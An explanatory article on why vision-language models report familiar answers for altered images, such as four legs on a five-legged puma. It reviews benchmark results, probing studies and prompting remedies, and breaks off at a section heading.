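# Correcting a vision-language model's visual assumptions by prompting, and when it works

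## What is a visual assumption, and how can a prompt correct it?

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Users of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can attach a photograph and ask what is in it. The answers are mostly right for ordinary photographs, but when a picture is unusual, the models tend to make the mistake of describing what pictures of that kind usually show. For example, five leading models of 2025 all answered that a puma had four legs when shown an image edited to give it five.

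Such an answer comes from a visual assumption, a default belief about what an image shows that the model applies even when the image contradicts it. The easiest remedy is to add a heuristic to the prompt, meaning a plain-language rule that tells the model how to look or reason. Anyone can write one, it needs no access to the model's internals, and it takes effect at once. Whether it works depends partly on how the image has already been processed by the time the model applies the rule.

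### How the model works, and where the prompt enters

Most vision-language models have three parts that run in sequence. A vision encoder, a neural network trained on pictures, cuts the image into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes it. A projection, usually a small network, converts those vectors into the form in which the language model receives words. The language model then takes the converted patches and the user's question as one sequence and produces the answer a piece at a time.

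The parts differ greatly in size. ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a vision encoder with 532 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) joined to a language model with 20 billion active parameters, nearly forty times as many. Most of what such a system has learned about the world is probably in the language model. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (2026), Vo, Nguyen and colleagues suspect that visual assumptions start there. Developers often train the language model on text alone and attach the vision encoder later, and text from the internet repeats many times that chickens have two legs and that the US flag has 13 stripes. The language model has therefore learned answers to many questions about images before it receives its first one. Some developers mix text and images from the beginning of training, which makes the division into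 three parts less clean, but those models also learn from a great deal of text.

In the common design, the encoder processes the image without seeing the question, so it produces the same vectors for the puma whether the user asks about its legs or the weather behind it. The prompt goes to the language model, where its wording can change how much weight the model gives to those vectors relative to its stored knowledge. The wording can also make the model describe the animal's parts one by one before it gives a number, and it can make an unusual answer more likely.

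A prompt cannot restore a detail that the encoder failed to record. It also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the tendency to answer "four" returns in the next conversation. Image tools can partly overcome the first limit, because a prompt can lead the model to crop and enlarge the legs, and the encoder then processes the crop as a new image. Without tools, a heuristic can help only when the evidence reaches the language model. Evidence about leg counts seems to reach it rather well, at least in the one small model whose internals Vo and colleagues examined.

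### Kinds of visual assumption

Remembered facts are the clearest example of a visual assumption. A chicken has two legs, an Adidas logo has three stripes, and a chessboard has eight rows. A model will often report those numbers even for a picture in which someone has changed them. The puma is one such case. The researchers call this kind of picture a counterfactual image, meaning that it shows something familiar, altered so that the usual answer is wrong.

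The same thing happens with optical illusions. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal to people because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. The textbook answer to "Are the two circles equal in size?" is yes. If someone redraws the figure so that the two circles differ in size, most models still repeat the textbook answer, which is now wrong.

An assumption can also come from the picture itself. Vo and colleagues drew grids where the number of dots per cell rises steadily from the edge to the centre, then changed a single cell. The models often gave the number that would fit the pattern. No website contains these grids, so the error cannot come from memory. The most obvious prompt, an instruction to rely only on the image, may not help here because the misleading pattern is in the image.

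Visual assumptions can also come from the familiar meanings of symbols. For example, a puzzle might define red as "go" and green as "stop", and the model might solve it as if the usual meanings held. The model may still have perceived every light correctly. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) uses the term *semantic fixation* in its title for errors of this kind.

The last kind of visual assumption is a default viewpoint. If the puma faces the camera and the question is whether it has raised its left or right front paw, a model that answers from the camera's viewpoint will name the wrong one. The error comes from an unstated choice of viewpoint, not from anything unusual in the picture.

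### Six ways to word a correction

Researchers have tried a few types of heuristics. The table gives one example of each for the five-legged puma and shows what the prompt writer has to know in advance.

| Type of heuristic | Wording for the puma | What the writer must know |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | "Set aside what you know about the subject. Answer only from what you can see." | Nothing about the image or the question |
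| Request to double-check | After the first answer: "Look at the image again, then confirm or correct your number." | Nothing about the image or the question |
| Step-by-step procedure | "Go from head to tail. Point out each leg where it leaves the body, number it, and give the last number." | That the task is to count legs |
| Case hint | "The animal in this picture has an unusual number of legs." | That this particular image is abnormal |
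| Worked examples | A dog labelled "four legs", a cat labelled "five legs", then the puma | What sort of abnormality to expect |
| Redefinition of terms | "Call any limb that runs from the body to the ground a support. How many supports are there?" | Which word calls up the assumption |

How a result should be interpreted depends on the right-hand column. A general warning or a request to double-check is a general heuristic, meaning that it names no particular task. A developer can put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. The procedure for counting legs is a task-specific heuristic. It doesn't help with a question about a flag, but someone can still write it without having seen the picture.

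A case hint is much less practical, because only someone who has looked at the puma and noticed its fifth leg can write "an unusual number of legs". When this kind of hint raises accuracy, it shows that the model can get the answer from the image once something has weakened the assumption. That is worth knowing, but it doesn't provide a rule that anyone could apply to a thousand unseen photographs. Worked examples tend to have the same problem, since a five-legged cat in the prompt reveals that the question may involve extra legs.

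Any rule in a system prompt will also apply to images of normal pumas, which are far more common than altered ones. If a rule makes a model report five legs on the altered animal but sometimes on a normal one too, it may not be worth using. Testing for this requires control images, which are matched pictures without the feature that triggers the assumption.

### The VLMBias benchmark

Much of the evidence on visual assumptions comes from VLMBias, a benchmark by Vo and colleagues. Its main design choice was to use neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" or "Count the legs of this animal", which don't name the species. Several earlier benchmarks included the false belief in the question, for instance "Is the mouse smaller than the cat?" for a picture of a giant mouse. A wrong answer could then come from the wording as easily as from the image.

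For the animals, the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini list 100 well-known species. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash drew each one from the side and then added a leg. People reviewed the results and kept 91 pictures in which the extra leg was clearly visible: 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. The researchers also used image generators for the logos, and drew the pictures for the other five domains with code. They prepared every picture at three sizes, which made little difference to the scores, and ended up with 1,392 images in total.

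They then tested five models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. As a sanity check, the models first had to identify the subject and give the usual count for 66 unaltered images. All five scored 100%, so a failure on the altered puma does not come from failing to recognise a puma. For the illusions, the check was whether a model could name the illusion and its textbook answer. The grids had no such check because they were new.

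The scores on the benchmark itself were very low. In the table, accuracy is the share of correct answers, and the bias rate is the share of answers that match the one predicted from the assumption, such as "four" for the puma. Both are percentages averaged over the five models.

| Domain | Images | What the researchers altered | Accuracy | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 273 | One leg added | 2.12 | 94.14 |
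| Logos | 207 | A stripe, curve, point or similar element changed | 6.13 | 92.99 |
| Flags | 120 | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.25 | 88.92 |
| Chess pieces | 144 | One piece removed or replaced | 26.25 | 67.92 |
| Game boards | 84 | One row or column added or removed | 2.26 | 93.45 |
| Optical illusions | 396 | Half left as they were, half changed to reverse the answer | 50.87 | 49.05 |
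| Patterned grids | 168 | One cell changed | 22.44 | 43.45 |
| Mean of the domains | | | 17.05 | 75.70 |

The mean accuracy of 17.05% if anything overstates how well the models did. Half of the illusion images are originals and the questions are yes-or-no, so a model that always gives the textbook answer scores about 50% in that domain without using the image. Without the illusions, the mean accuracy is 11.4% and the mean bias rate is 80.1%. The chess result also combines very different scores. The three thinking models, which developers train to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, scored between 27% and 44% on chess pieces, and the other two scored below 10%.

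Rewording the question did not remove the problem. When researchers showed the models the altered pictures and asked "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" or the equivalent for the other domains, the models were right 25.11% of the time, against 100% on the originals. Vo and colleagues also ran o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 five times, and on average the most frequent answer to a question accounted for 92.79% of the attempts. Taking a majority vote over several attempts would therefore achieve almost nothing. Both models also reported high confidence in their answers, at 91.25% on average.

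People do far better than the models on the same animals. In a study with 78 participants, each person saw ten pictures, half of them altered, for a fixed time each, and then had unlimited time to answer. The 16 people who had two seconds per picture were right about the altered animals 93.75% of the time (75 of 80 answers), compared with 2.12% for the models. The group was small, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters. At a fifth of a second, human accuracy fell to 50%, and about a third of the answers were the familiar number. People evidently have the same assumption and fall back on it when they have too little time to look. A second or two of looking lets them correct it, but the models of 2025 did not make that correction.

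GPT-5, which OpenAI released after the main experiments, scored 30.72%. Most of the improvement came from chess pieces, where it scored 84.72%, compared with 4.76% on animals.

### Why accuracy needs the bias rate beside it

Across all of VLMBias in 2025, 17.05% of answers about altered images were correct, 75.70% matched the assumption, and 7.25% were wrong in some other way. Accuracy alone would not show whether the models simply count badly. The small share of other errors is evidence against that, because a model that miscounts at random should answer "three" or "six" for the puma fairly often.

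The bias rate alone can mislead even more, especially in judging a heuristic. In one experiment on the altered animals, Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini worked examples and a case hint. The bias rate fell from 97.25% to 13.04%, but accuracy rose only from 0.18% to 8.30%. The prompt mostly stopped the model from answering "four" but didn't get it to count, and nearly 79% of its answers were now wrong in some other way. The bias rate can also mislead when comparing models. On VLMBias, xAI's Grok-4 had a slightly lower bias rate than GPT-5 (54.32% against 57.36%) but was 13 points less accurate.

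A later benchmark, PriVE-Bench, uses this three-way split to score answers. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that on counting questions about altered images, GPT-5 gave 15.1% correct answers, 84.5% that followed the assumption and 0.4% other errors. It was right on 93.2% of the unaltered versions, so there is little doubt that the assumption caused the errors. The benchmark's medical images are harder to interpret. GPT-5 followed the assumption on 66.3% of the altered ones, but it answered only 60.8% of the originals correctly. A model that cannot reliably read a normal scan may give the expected answer because it has no better one, so not every such case shows an assumption overriding the evidence. The bias rate, the share of answers that follow the assumption, is most informative when accuracy on the originals is close to perfect and the question allows more than two answers.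 On yes-or-no questions, like those about the illusions, it is little more than 100% minus the accuracy.

### Scores in 2026

The 2025 baseline is out of date. The page for ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0*, a family of models from the Chinese company behind TikTok, lists some of the newest published scores. They cover several 2026 models, the best of which answers four in five questions correctly.

| Model | VLMBias accuracy (%) |
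|---|---|
| Seed2.0 Lite (April version) | 80.6 |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 77.4 |
| Seed2.0 Lite (February version) | 74.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro High | 73.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.4 High | 42.8 |

ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) reports scores from the months before, listing 26.5% for the thinking version of Seed1.5-VL, 30.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 50.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and 62.0% for Seed1.8. Accuracy therefore more than doubled between ByteDance's two models in about a year. The scoring does not exactly match the original study's, since the model card lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 24.3% and Vo and colleagues measured 16.02%, but that eight-point difference is far too small to explain the rise.

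Researchers measured many of the effects of heuristics on models that got fewer than one in five altered images right. A heuristic that added two points on those models might add more, or nothing, on a model that already gets four in five right. The improvement is also very uneven across models. GPT-5.4 High scored only about 12 points above GPT-5, so how much a user needs a corrective prompt depends heavily on the model.

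The 2026 tables give accuracy but not bias rate, so they don't show whether the remaining errors are mostly the familiar answer. The best available hint comes from results for a slightly older model, GPT-5.2, in *Beyond Perception Errors*. It had an accuracy of 35.7% and a bias rate of 56.5% on the VLMBias game boards, and 33.1% and 63.8% on the logos. GPT-4.1, tested alongside it, had bias rates of 97.6% and 83.8%. GPT-5.2 made fewer mistakes than GPT-4.1, but in most of them it still gave the familiar answer.

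## Where does the assumption override the image?

A model that reports four legs on the five-legged puma may have failed to register the fifth leg, or it may have registered the leg and answered "four" anyway. A prompt is much more likely to help in the second case, but the answers alone don't show which case applies. Vo and colleagues showed five commercial models from 2025 an original animal next to its altered copy and asked whether the two had the same number of legs. The models correctly answered "no" only 11.76% of the time, when random guessing would score 50%. A model could answer this way because it can't make out the extra leg or because it applies the usual count to both pictures. To separate the two explanations, researchers have examined the internals of open models, most of them much smaller than the commercial ones.

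### A linear probe for the fifth leg

A linear probe is a very simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal numbers. If the probe can work out the leg count from those numbers, they must contain information related to it. Vo and colleagues probed LLaVA-OneVision-S, which joins a vision encoder of 400 million parameters to a language model of 500 million. They proceeded in five steps:

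1. They generated 6,594 pictures of mammals with four or five legs, using the same method as for the benchmark.
2. They ran each picture through the model without changing its weights and recorded the vectors at three points: at the output of the vision encoder, after the projection, and at the last layer of the language model.
3. At each point they averaged the vectors into a single list of numbers, *h*, with 1,152 entries at the encoder and 896 at the two later points.
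4. They trained a logistic regression on 5,598 of the pictures. It computes the probability of "five legs" as σ(*w*·*h* + *b*): it multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Training sets only the weights *w* and the constant *b*.
5. They tested the probe on 696 pictures that had played no part in its training.

For comparison, they did the same with plain drawings of four or five rectangles, where no stored knowledge favours either number.

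| Source of the answer | Mammals, accuracy (%) | Rectangles, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the vision encoder | 95.26 | 99.42 |
| Probe after the projection | 91.24 | 98.41 |
| Probe on the last language-model layer | 89.08 | 100.00 |
| The full model's own answers | 49.71 | 65.52 |

The model answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals, and its score on mammals was what it would get by always giving that answer. Yet a simple formula applied to the model's last layer could still tell four-legged from five-legged animals about nine times out of ten. Most of the accuracy is therefore lost when the model turns that information into an answer.

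The probe's success does not prove that the model uses this information. The probe's task is also easier than the model's, since it only chooses between two options and was trained on thousands of labelled examples. It may not even be relying on the number of legs. The image generator was instructed to put the extra leg in the middle of the body, so a probe could succeed by detecting a leg in an odd place or traces of the editing. But the probe did even better on the rectangles, which involve no such editing, so the encoder probably does record the difference between four and five.

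The model got only 65.52% of the rectangles right, although it had no usual answer to fall back on and the probe on its last layer scored 100%. Part of its trouble with animals is therefore probably weak counting. These results come from one model with a tiny language component, and outsiders cannot run the same test on GPT-5 or Claude because they cannot access those models' internal activations.

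### Following the count to the answer

Averaging hides whether the leg count reaches the vector at the end of the prompt, from which a language model produces its answer. The count could be present only in the vectors for the image. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, therefore placed their probes at that final position. They trained a separate probe, a small neural network, for every layer of two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. Each probe had to pick a count from one to nine.

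They then looked at VLMBias questions on which the model had given the familiar count. In 49.8% of these errors for the 3-billion-parameter version, and 62.5% for the 7-billion version, a reliable probe at some middle layer assigned the true count a probability above one half. In those cases the true count had reached the position the probes read, but later layers shifted towards the familiar one. In the other cases the probes found no strong trace of the true count there, so either the encoder missed the detail or the language model never carried it to that position.

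Zhou and colleagues also tested which layers affect the answer, using the smaller model and 197 pairs of normal and altered pictures. The model answered 138 of the normal pictures correctly but only 6 of the altered ones. For each pair, they ran the normal picture and, at one chosen layer, replaced the vector at the end of the prompt with the one from the altered picture. They then measured the change in the margin, which is the model's score for the altered picture's count minus its score for the familiar count. Swaps in the early and middle layers barely changed the margin. At layer 27 of 36, the average change jumped from 0.067 to 0.223, almost entirely in the attention step, where the model draws information from other positions. The average change reached 0.301 at the last layer.

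Swapping the final vector is equivalent to using the altered picture's output, so that last figure means the edit moves the margin by only 0.301 on average. The scores are logarithmic, so this multiplies the odds of the true count against the familiar one by *e*^0.301, or about 1.35. If a model favoured "four" by twenty to one on the normal puma, an extra leg with the average effect would reduce that to about fifteen to one, a shift in the right direction but far too small to change the answer.

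The researchers made these swaps in only one model. A weaker, correlational test gave similar results in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, where changes in the internal count accompanied changes in the answer mainly in the later layers.

### Attention to the right parts

Attention weights determine how much the model draws from each earlier position, including those that hold image patches, so researchers can lay them over the picture as a heat map. Vo and colleagues did this for the last layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Given an Audi logo with five rings, the model attended strongly to all five but answered "4". Their maps for three-legged animals, flags and patterned grids show the same mismatch between attention and answer.

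These are selected pictures, but *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found the pattern in a larger statistical test. The deeper layers gave more attention to the relevant region than to the rest of the image, whether or not the final answer was correct.

The amount of attention still seems to matter. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) built a set of 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures and marked the parts to be counted. On the altered pictures, those parts received 35.2% more attention in Qwen3-VL-8B, and 19.6% more in Google's Gemma-3-4B, when the answer was correct than when it was wrong. The researchers then doubled or tripled the attention weights on the marked parts in selected components of 14 open models. Accuracy rose by an average of only 3.3 points, even though they tried 12 settings and kept the best one for each model. Too little attention is therefore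 probably a small part of the problem, though such a blunt intervention gives only limited evidence.

Missing parts were harder for the models than extra ones. When the edit removed something, such as one of a dog's four legs, 64–67% of answers matched the usual count, compared with 22–36% when the edit added something. A missing leg, unlike an extra one, gives the model no region to attend to.

### Why a blue strawberry is easier

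The assumption does not always override the image. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, showed five open models familiar objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. When asked the colour of the strawberry in the picture, the models usually said blue. They did worse when asked what colour a strawberry usually is, with the blue one in view. Their accuracy was between 17.7% and 55.7%, because they often reported the colour in the picture.

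The researchers traced the remembered answers to between 2.5% and 4.8% of the attention heads, units that each compute their own attention weights. Most of these heads were in the second half of the network. Disabling them switched 68–96% of the remembered answers to the colour in the picture, but changed at most 7.5% of the answers that already followed the picture. These figures cover only objects on which the model had answered both questions correctly, so they describe how a model selects between two answers it can give. For these objects, changing "here" to "usually" in the question was enough to switch the answer.

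Colour is probably easy because nearly every patch of the strawberry shows it, whereas no single patch of an animal shows how many legs it has. Large differences between tasks also appear in GPT-5, a much bigger model. *Seeing What Is Actually There* reports that, on the altered images in PriVE-Bench, GPT-5 answered 85.1% of the industrial questions correctly but only 15.1% of the counting questions. A rule that corrects errors on one kind of question may therefore have none to correct on another.

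### When the false number is in the prompt

A prompt can itself conflict with the image. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the user overstates how many objects a picture contains. They selected images from CountBench, a counting benchmark, that a model counted correctly when asked directly. They then asked the model to describe one to five more objects than the picture contained, for example four waterlilies in a picture of three.

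When the picture contained two to four objects, the three models tested mostly gave the true number. They followed the prompt's wrong count in about 20–40% of cases, usually when it was off by one. Above four objects, they followed it up to 80–90% of the time, and the size of the error hardly mattered. One model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine.

Uncertainty may explain part of the change. On the direct question, the models gave the correct number a high probability for up to four objects and a lower one for five or more. Across individual pictures, however, the correlation between these probabilities and copying was only moderate in Qwen2-VL (0.37) and Janus-Pro (0.46), and weak in LLaVA-OneVision (0.1).

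To find where the copying happens, Rudman and colleagues disabled attention heads one at a time, replacing each head's output with its average. They noted which heads, when disabled, made the model switch from the prompt's number to the true one. They then disabled the most effective ones together, three in Qwen2-VL and ten in each of the other models. The table gives percentages of answers to the misleading prompts.

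| Model | Prompt's number, before | Prompt's number, after | True number, before | True number, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 42.58 | 1.42 | 45.68 | 77.80 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.51 | 3.22 | 37.70 | 70.66 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 64.10 | 10.19 | 30.54 | 70.90 |

Disabling random heads from the same layers had a much smaller effect. The intervention did not damage ordinary counting, since accuracy on the direct question changed by about a point in two models and rose by more than four points in LLaVA-OneVision. The intervention also reduced the copying of false colours, from 99% to 5% of answers in LLaVA-OneVision but only from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro.

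Many of the heads are in the very first layers of the language model. Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision use the same language model but different vision encoders, and the same two heads ranked highest in both, so the copying probably originates in the language model. It differs from recalling that pumas have four legs, which seems to affect the answer much later. All three models have about 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may work differently.

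### Answers with no image at all

Some models answer questions about images they haven't been given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. In a separate test on six standard benchmarks, four such models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy without the images. Wording mattered here too, as accuracy fell markedly when the models were told there was no image and asked to guess.

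In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) investigated whether models also answer in this way when they do have the image. This is impossible to observe directly, so they compared each answer with the one the model gave without the image. If the two answers were the same and similarly worded, they labelled the answer with the image a mirage. If the model said that it could not answer without the image, they counted its answer with the image as genuine. They also paired rewordings of the same question that had led to opposite labels, so that a probe could not succeed just by recognising the topic.

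Linear probes on the main activations of Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B recovered the label with 57–75% accuracy, depending on the benchmark (guessing would give 50%). A classifier that used only the text of the responses did worse. A different type of probe, which compared the activations with and without the image, reached 97.4% on radiology questions for Ovis. Part of that accuracy probably comes from how the labels were defined, because they depend on how similar the two answers are. The researchers found no such signal in the vision encoder or the projection.

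Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest two mechanisms. A model may ignore the image and answer from the text of the question, or it may form a false internal picture and answer from that. The distinction would matter for prompting, because an instruction to rely on the image might redirect a model that is using only the text, but would help less with one that treats a false picture as the real one. For now, the two mechanisms are a hypothesis based on differences between benchmarks. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) also places the problem between the model's internal representation and its response, but it does not establish the cause either.

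### Are larger models more biased?

If stored knowledge causes the errors, models that know more might make more of them. Vo and colleagues found some support for this in two families of open models.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Accuracy (%) | Bias rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 12 | 12.15 | 58.96 |
| Pixtral-Large | 124 | 13.60 | 72.31 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7 | 16.62 | 52.56 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72 | 13.87 | 67.94 |

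The larger models had higher bias rates than the smaller ones, but this is not much of a disadvantage because their accuracy was about the same. They gave the expected wrong answer more often and other wrong answers less often. The share of other wrong answers fell from about 29% to 14% for Pixtral and from 31% to 18% for Qwen.

Newer models mostly show the opposite trend. Alzahrani and colleagues tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, which averaged 91.6% on normal pictures and 49.5% on altered ones. Within the open families, larger models were generally more accurate on the altered pictures and less biased, except in Gemma-3. The comparison isn't exact, because these questions were multiple-choice and the largest open model had 32 billion parameters. Still, two pairs of older models are weak evidence that larger models need more correction. Size does not solve the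 problem either, since Sonnet 5 scored 47.5% on the altered pictures, while the open Gemma-4-31B scored 64.6%.

### What a prompt can be expected to change

These findings suggest that wording can help in many cases, but that discrediting the usual answer is not enough. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the altered detail has so little influence that even without a preference for "four", the odds of a correct count would be only slightly better than even. Something similar may have happened with o4-mini, where worked examples and a case hint removed most of the "four" answers but produced few correct counts. A prompt should work better if it also makes the model rely more on the relevant part of the image. *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025) reports that prompts focused on specific areas of the image can remove the bias in Qwen2.5-VL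 and Kimi-VL.

Including a number in a prompt is risky because a model told that the puma has five legs may copy the number instead of counting. The results on overstated counts suggest that copying is most likely above four objects, where the model's own count is least certain. The phrase "an unusual number of legs" avoids this problem because it gives the model no number to copy.

Prompt wording can't recover details that the encoder never recorded, and small details are the most likely to be lost. The five commercial models in VLMBias were right about 17.57% of the altered shoe logos but only 0.44% of the altered car logos, which usually take up much less of the picture. Size may not fully explain this, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to all five rings of an altered Audi logo. If the encoder missed the fifth ring, a strong hint might still make the model answer "five", but it would then give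 the same answer for a normal Audi logo.

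## Does telling a model to ignore prior knowledge help it count?

It helps a little. Vo and colleagues' plainest instruction was to assume nothing from prior knowledge and answer only from the image. It raised mean accuracy across VLMBias from 17.05% to 18.92%. Prompts that reveal more about the picture can help much more, and one raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the altered animals from 9.52% to 60.81%. But the more a prompt reveals, the harder it is to tell whether the model got its answer from the image or from the prompt.

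### Instructions that reveal nothing about the image

Vo and colleagues began every question with an instruction to rely on the image. In a separate test, they let the model answer first and then asked it to double-check and give a final number. The table gives the accuracy (%) over all seven domains.

| Model | No added prompt | Rely only on the image | Double-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.02 | 19.72 | 20.22 |
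| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 16.59 | 19.29 | 20.86 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.88 | 14.38 | 16.00 |
| o3 | 18.50 | 18.94 | 21.02 |
| o4-mini | 20.25 | 22.25 | 20.61 |
| Mean | 17.05 | 18.92 | 19.75 |

The mean gains are 1.87 and 2.70 points. On balance, the first prompt corrected about one error in 44 and the second about one in 31. Some of the smaller gains may be chance. Across five runs of the unmodified questions, the standard deviation of the accuracy was 0.68 points for o4-mini and 0.36 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, so a gain of half a point or less is weak evidence that a prompt helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 gained between 2.7 and 4.3 points from each prompt, and those gains are probably real.

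Telling a model to report only what is visible may do so little because the model already presents its assumption as something it can see. In the published replies, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was asked about a rooster with three legs and answered "two", adding that both legs were clearly visible. It gave the same answer with the instruction and after double-checking.

In other cases the instruction changed the answer without improving it. On the same rooster, o3 and o4-mini changed their answers from two legs to four. On a US flag with 12 stripes, Claude Sonnet 3.7 changed its answer from the familiar 13 to 7. These are single examples, but they show that a model can stop giving the familiar number and still get the count wrong.

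### Asking the model to locate each part first

Vo and colleagues also tested a task-specific prompt that asked the five models to locate each leg, count the legs one at a time and then state the total. They tried it only on the animals, where mean accuracy rose from 2.12% to 2.80%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 improved most, from 0% to 1.83%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 0%. The mean bias rate fell only slightly, from 94.14% to 93.05%.

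The models appeared to follow the procedure. For an image of a lion with five legs, all five models listed the legs individually, and every list contained two front legs and two hind legs. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the total as four before it listed any. A model can write such a list from general knowledge of lions, so the procedure may only produce the same wrong answer in more words.

Coordinates are harder to recall from memory than a phrase like "front left leg". *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* describes tests of prompts that ask for coordinates on three open models: Kimi-VL and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. The researchers used VLMBias pictures of animals and of flags with stars, and wrote three increasingly specific prompts for each.

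| Prompt | Animals | Flags with stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Count the legs | Count the objects in the image |
| 2 | Outline each leg, give its coordinates, and count | Count the stars |
| 3 | Outline each foot, give its coordinates, and count | Outline each star, give its coordinates, and count |

On the flags, the more specific prompts raised the Qwen models' accuracy substantially, to as much as 40%. Some of that gain occurred because the first prompt doesn't say what to count, so accuracy started low. On the animals, both Qwen models still did poorly. The smaller one was also unstable under the detailed prompts, and its counts were often far too low. The paper also makes the stronger claim that a focused prompt can remove the bias altogether, but its evidence for this comes from individual pictures.

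The two studies agree about legs, and the flag results suggest that asking for coordinates may help when the parts are separate and easy to outline. The study also found that the models paid more attention to the text they had already written under the specific prompts. This helps if the list of coordinates is right, but if the list omits a leg, the total will be wrong.

Some of the remaining errors come from difficulty counting many objects, not from assumptions. The same models counted plain circles, triangles and other shapes fairly well up to about ten, but did worse as the number rose towards 50. A flag with dozens of stars would be difficult for them even if they had never seen that flag before.

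### Warning that some images are altered

Alzahrani and colleagues designed CounterCount to limit this second problem. Most of the counts are low, such as four legs on a parrot or three chimneys on a cottage. The pictures cover 379 subjects in 17 categories, from mammals to currency symbols, and people checked every pair.

The researchers then added text to the questions warning the model that some images were digitally altered, so the counts might be unrealistic, and telling it to count only what it saw. Unlike the VLMBias instruction, this warning gives the model a reason to expect strange pictures. It is still a general heuristic, because it doesn't say whether the picture in question was altered.

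Averaged over 16 models, accuracy on the altered pictures rose by 4.3 points, from 49.5% to 53.8%, and the bias rate fell by 4.8 points from 39.1%. So on balance, correct answers replaced nearly all of the familiar answers that disappeared. The questions were multiple-choice with four options, so a model that rejected the familiar count and guessed among the other three would be right only a third of the time. The models did much better, which suggests that the warning made them use the image more. The warning had little effect on normal pictures.

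CounterCount's warning corrected about one error in 12, compared with one in 44 for the VLMBias instruction, so the great majority of errors remained in both studies. The reason for the difference is unclear because CounterCount also used newer models, smaller numbers, multiple-choice questions and different wording, and no experiment has varied these one at a time.

How much a warning could help also depends on the subject. The models gave the familiar count for 73% of the altered bugs but for only 9% of the altered buildings, where they already answered 82% correctly. They also answered 78% correctly on flags, although the models tested in VLMBias scored only 9.25% on that benchmark's flags. The kind of edit probably explains part of this difference. A typical CounterCount flag is a Japanese flag with two red circles, whereas a VLMBias flag may have 14 stripes instead of the original 13.

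People scored 97.5% on the altered pictures without the warning and 97.8% with it. But even the group without the warning knew to expect altered pictures, because every participant had to pass a qualifying trial in which six of the ten pictures were altered. The scores therefore don't quite show that people need no warning.

### Labelled examples and a case hint

Worked examples reveal more than a warning. Vo and colleagues tried them on the altered animals with two models, GPT-4.1 and the thinking model o4-mini. They made the prompt more explicit in three steps:

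1. Two labelled pictures came before the question, one of a normal animal with four legs and one of an altered animal with five.
2. The labels also stated that the number of legs had been verified.
3. The question itself carried a case hint, which said that this animal had an unusual number of legs.

The researchers varied the species in the examples and shuffled their order. In the table, "familiar" is the bias rate and "other" is the share of remaining wrong answers, all in percent.

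| Prompt | GPT-4.1: correct | Familiar | Other | o4-mini: correct | Familiar | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 9.52 | 79.67 | 10.81 | 0.18 | 97.25 | 2.57 |
| Two examples | 25.27 | 70.70 | 4.03 | 1.84 | 80.51 | 17.65 |
| Examples, "verified" | 23.81 | 72.53 | 3.66 | 2.57 | 77.94 | 19.49 |
| Examples, "verified", case hint | 60.81 | 30.40 | 8.79 | 8.30 | 13.04 | 78.66 |

The claim of verification made almost no difference to either model. The case hint made both models give the familiar answer far less often, but only GPT-4.1 became much more accurate. Compared with the plain question, GPT-4.1 gave the familiar answer 49 percentage points less often and the correct answer 51 points more often. With the same hint, o4-mini gave the familiar answer 84 points less often but the correct answer only 8 points more often, so roughly nine in ten of the familiar answers it stopped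 giving became a different wrong number.

A prompt can therefore make a model give up its default answer without making it read the image correctly. In one published reply, o4-mini had a hint that four was wrong, but it answered "six" for a tiger with five legs. It explained that the first example had one extra leg and the tiger had two.

Vo and colleagues link o4-mini's poor result to reports that thinking models hallucinate more. This is a guess, because the comparison includes only one thinking model and one other model, and the two differ in many other ways.

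### Why o4-mini rejected correct labels

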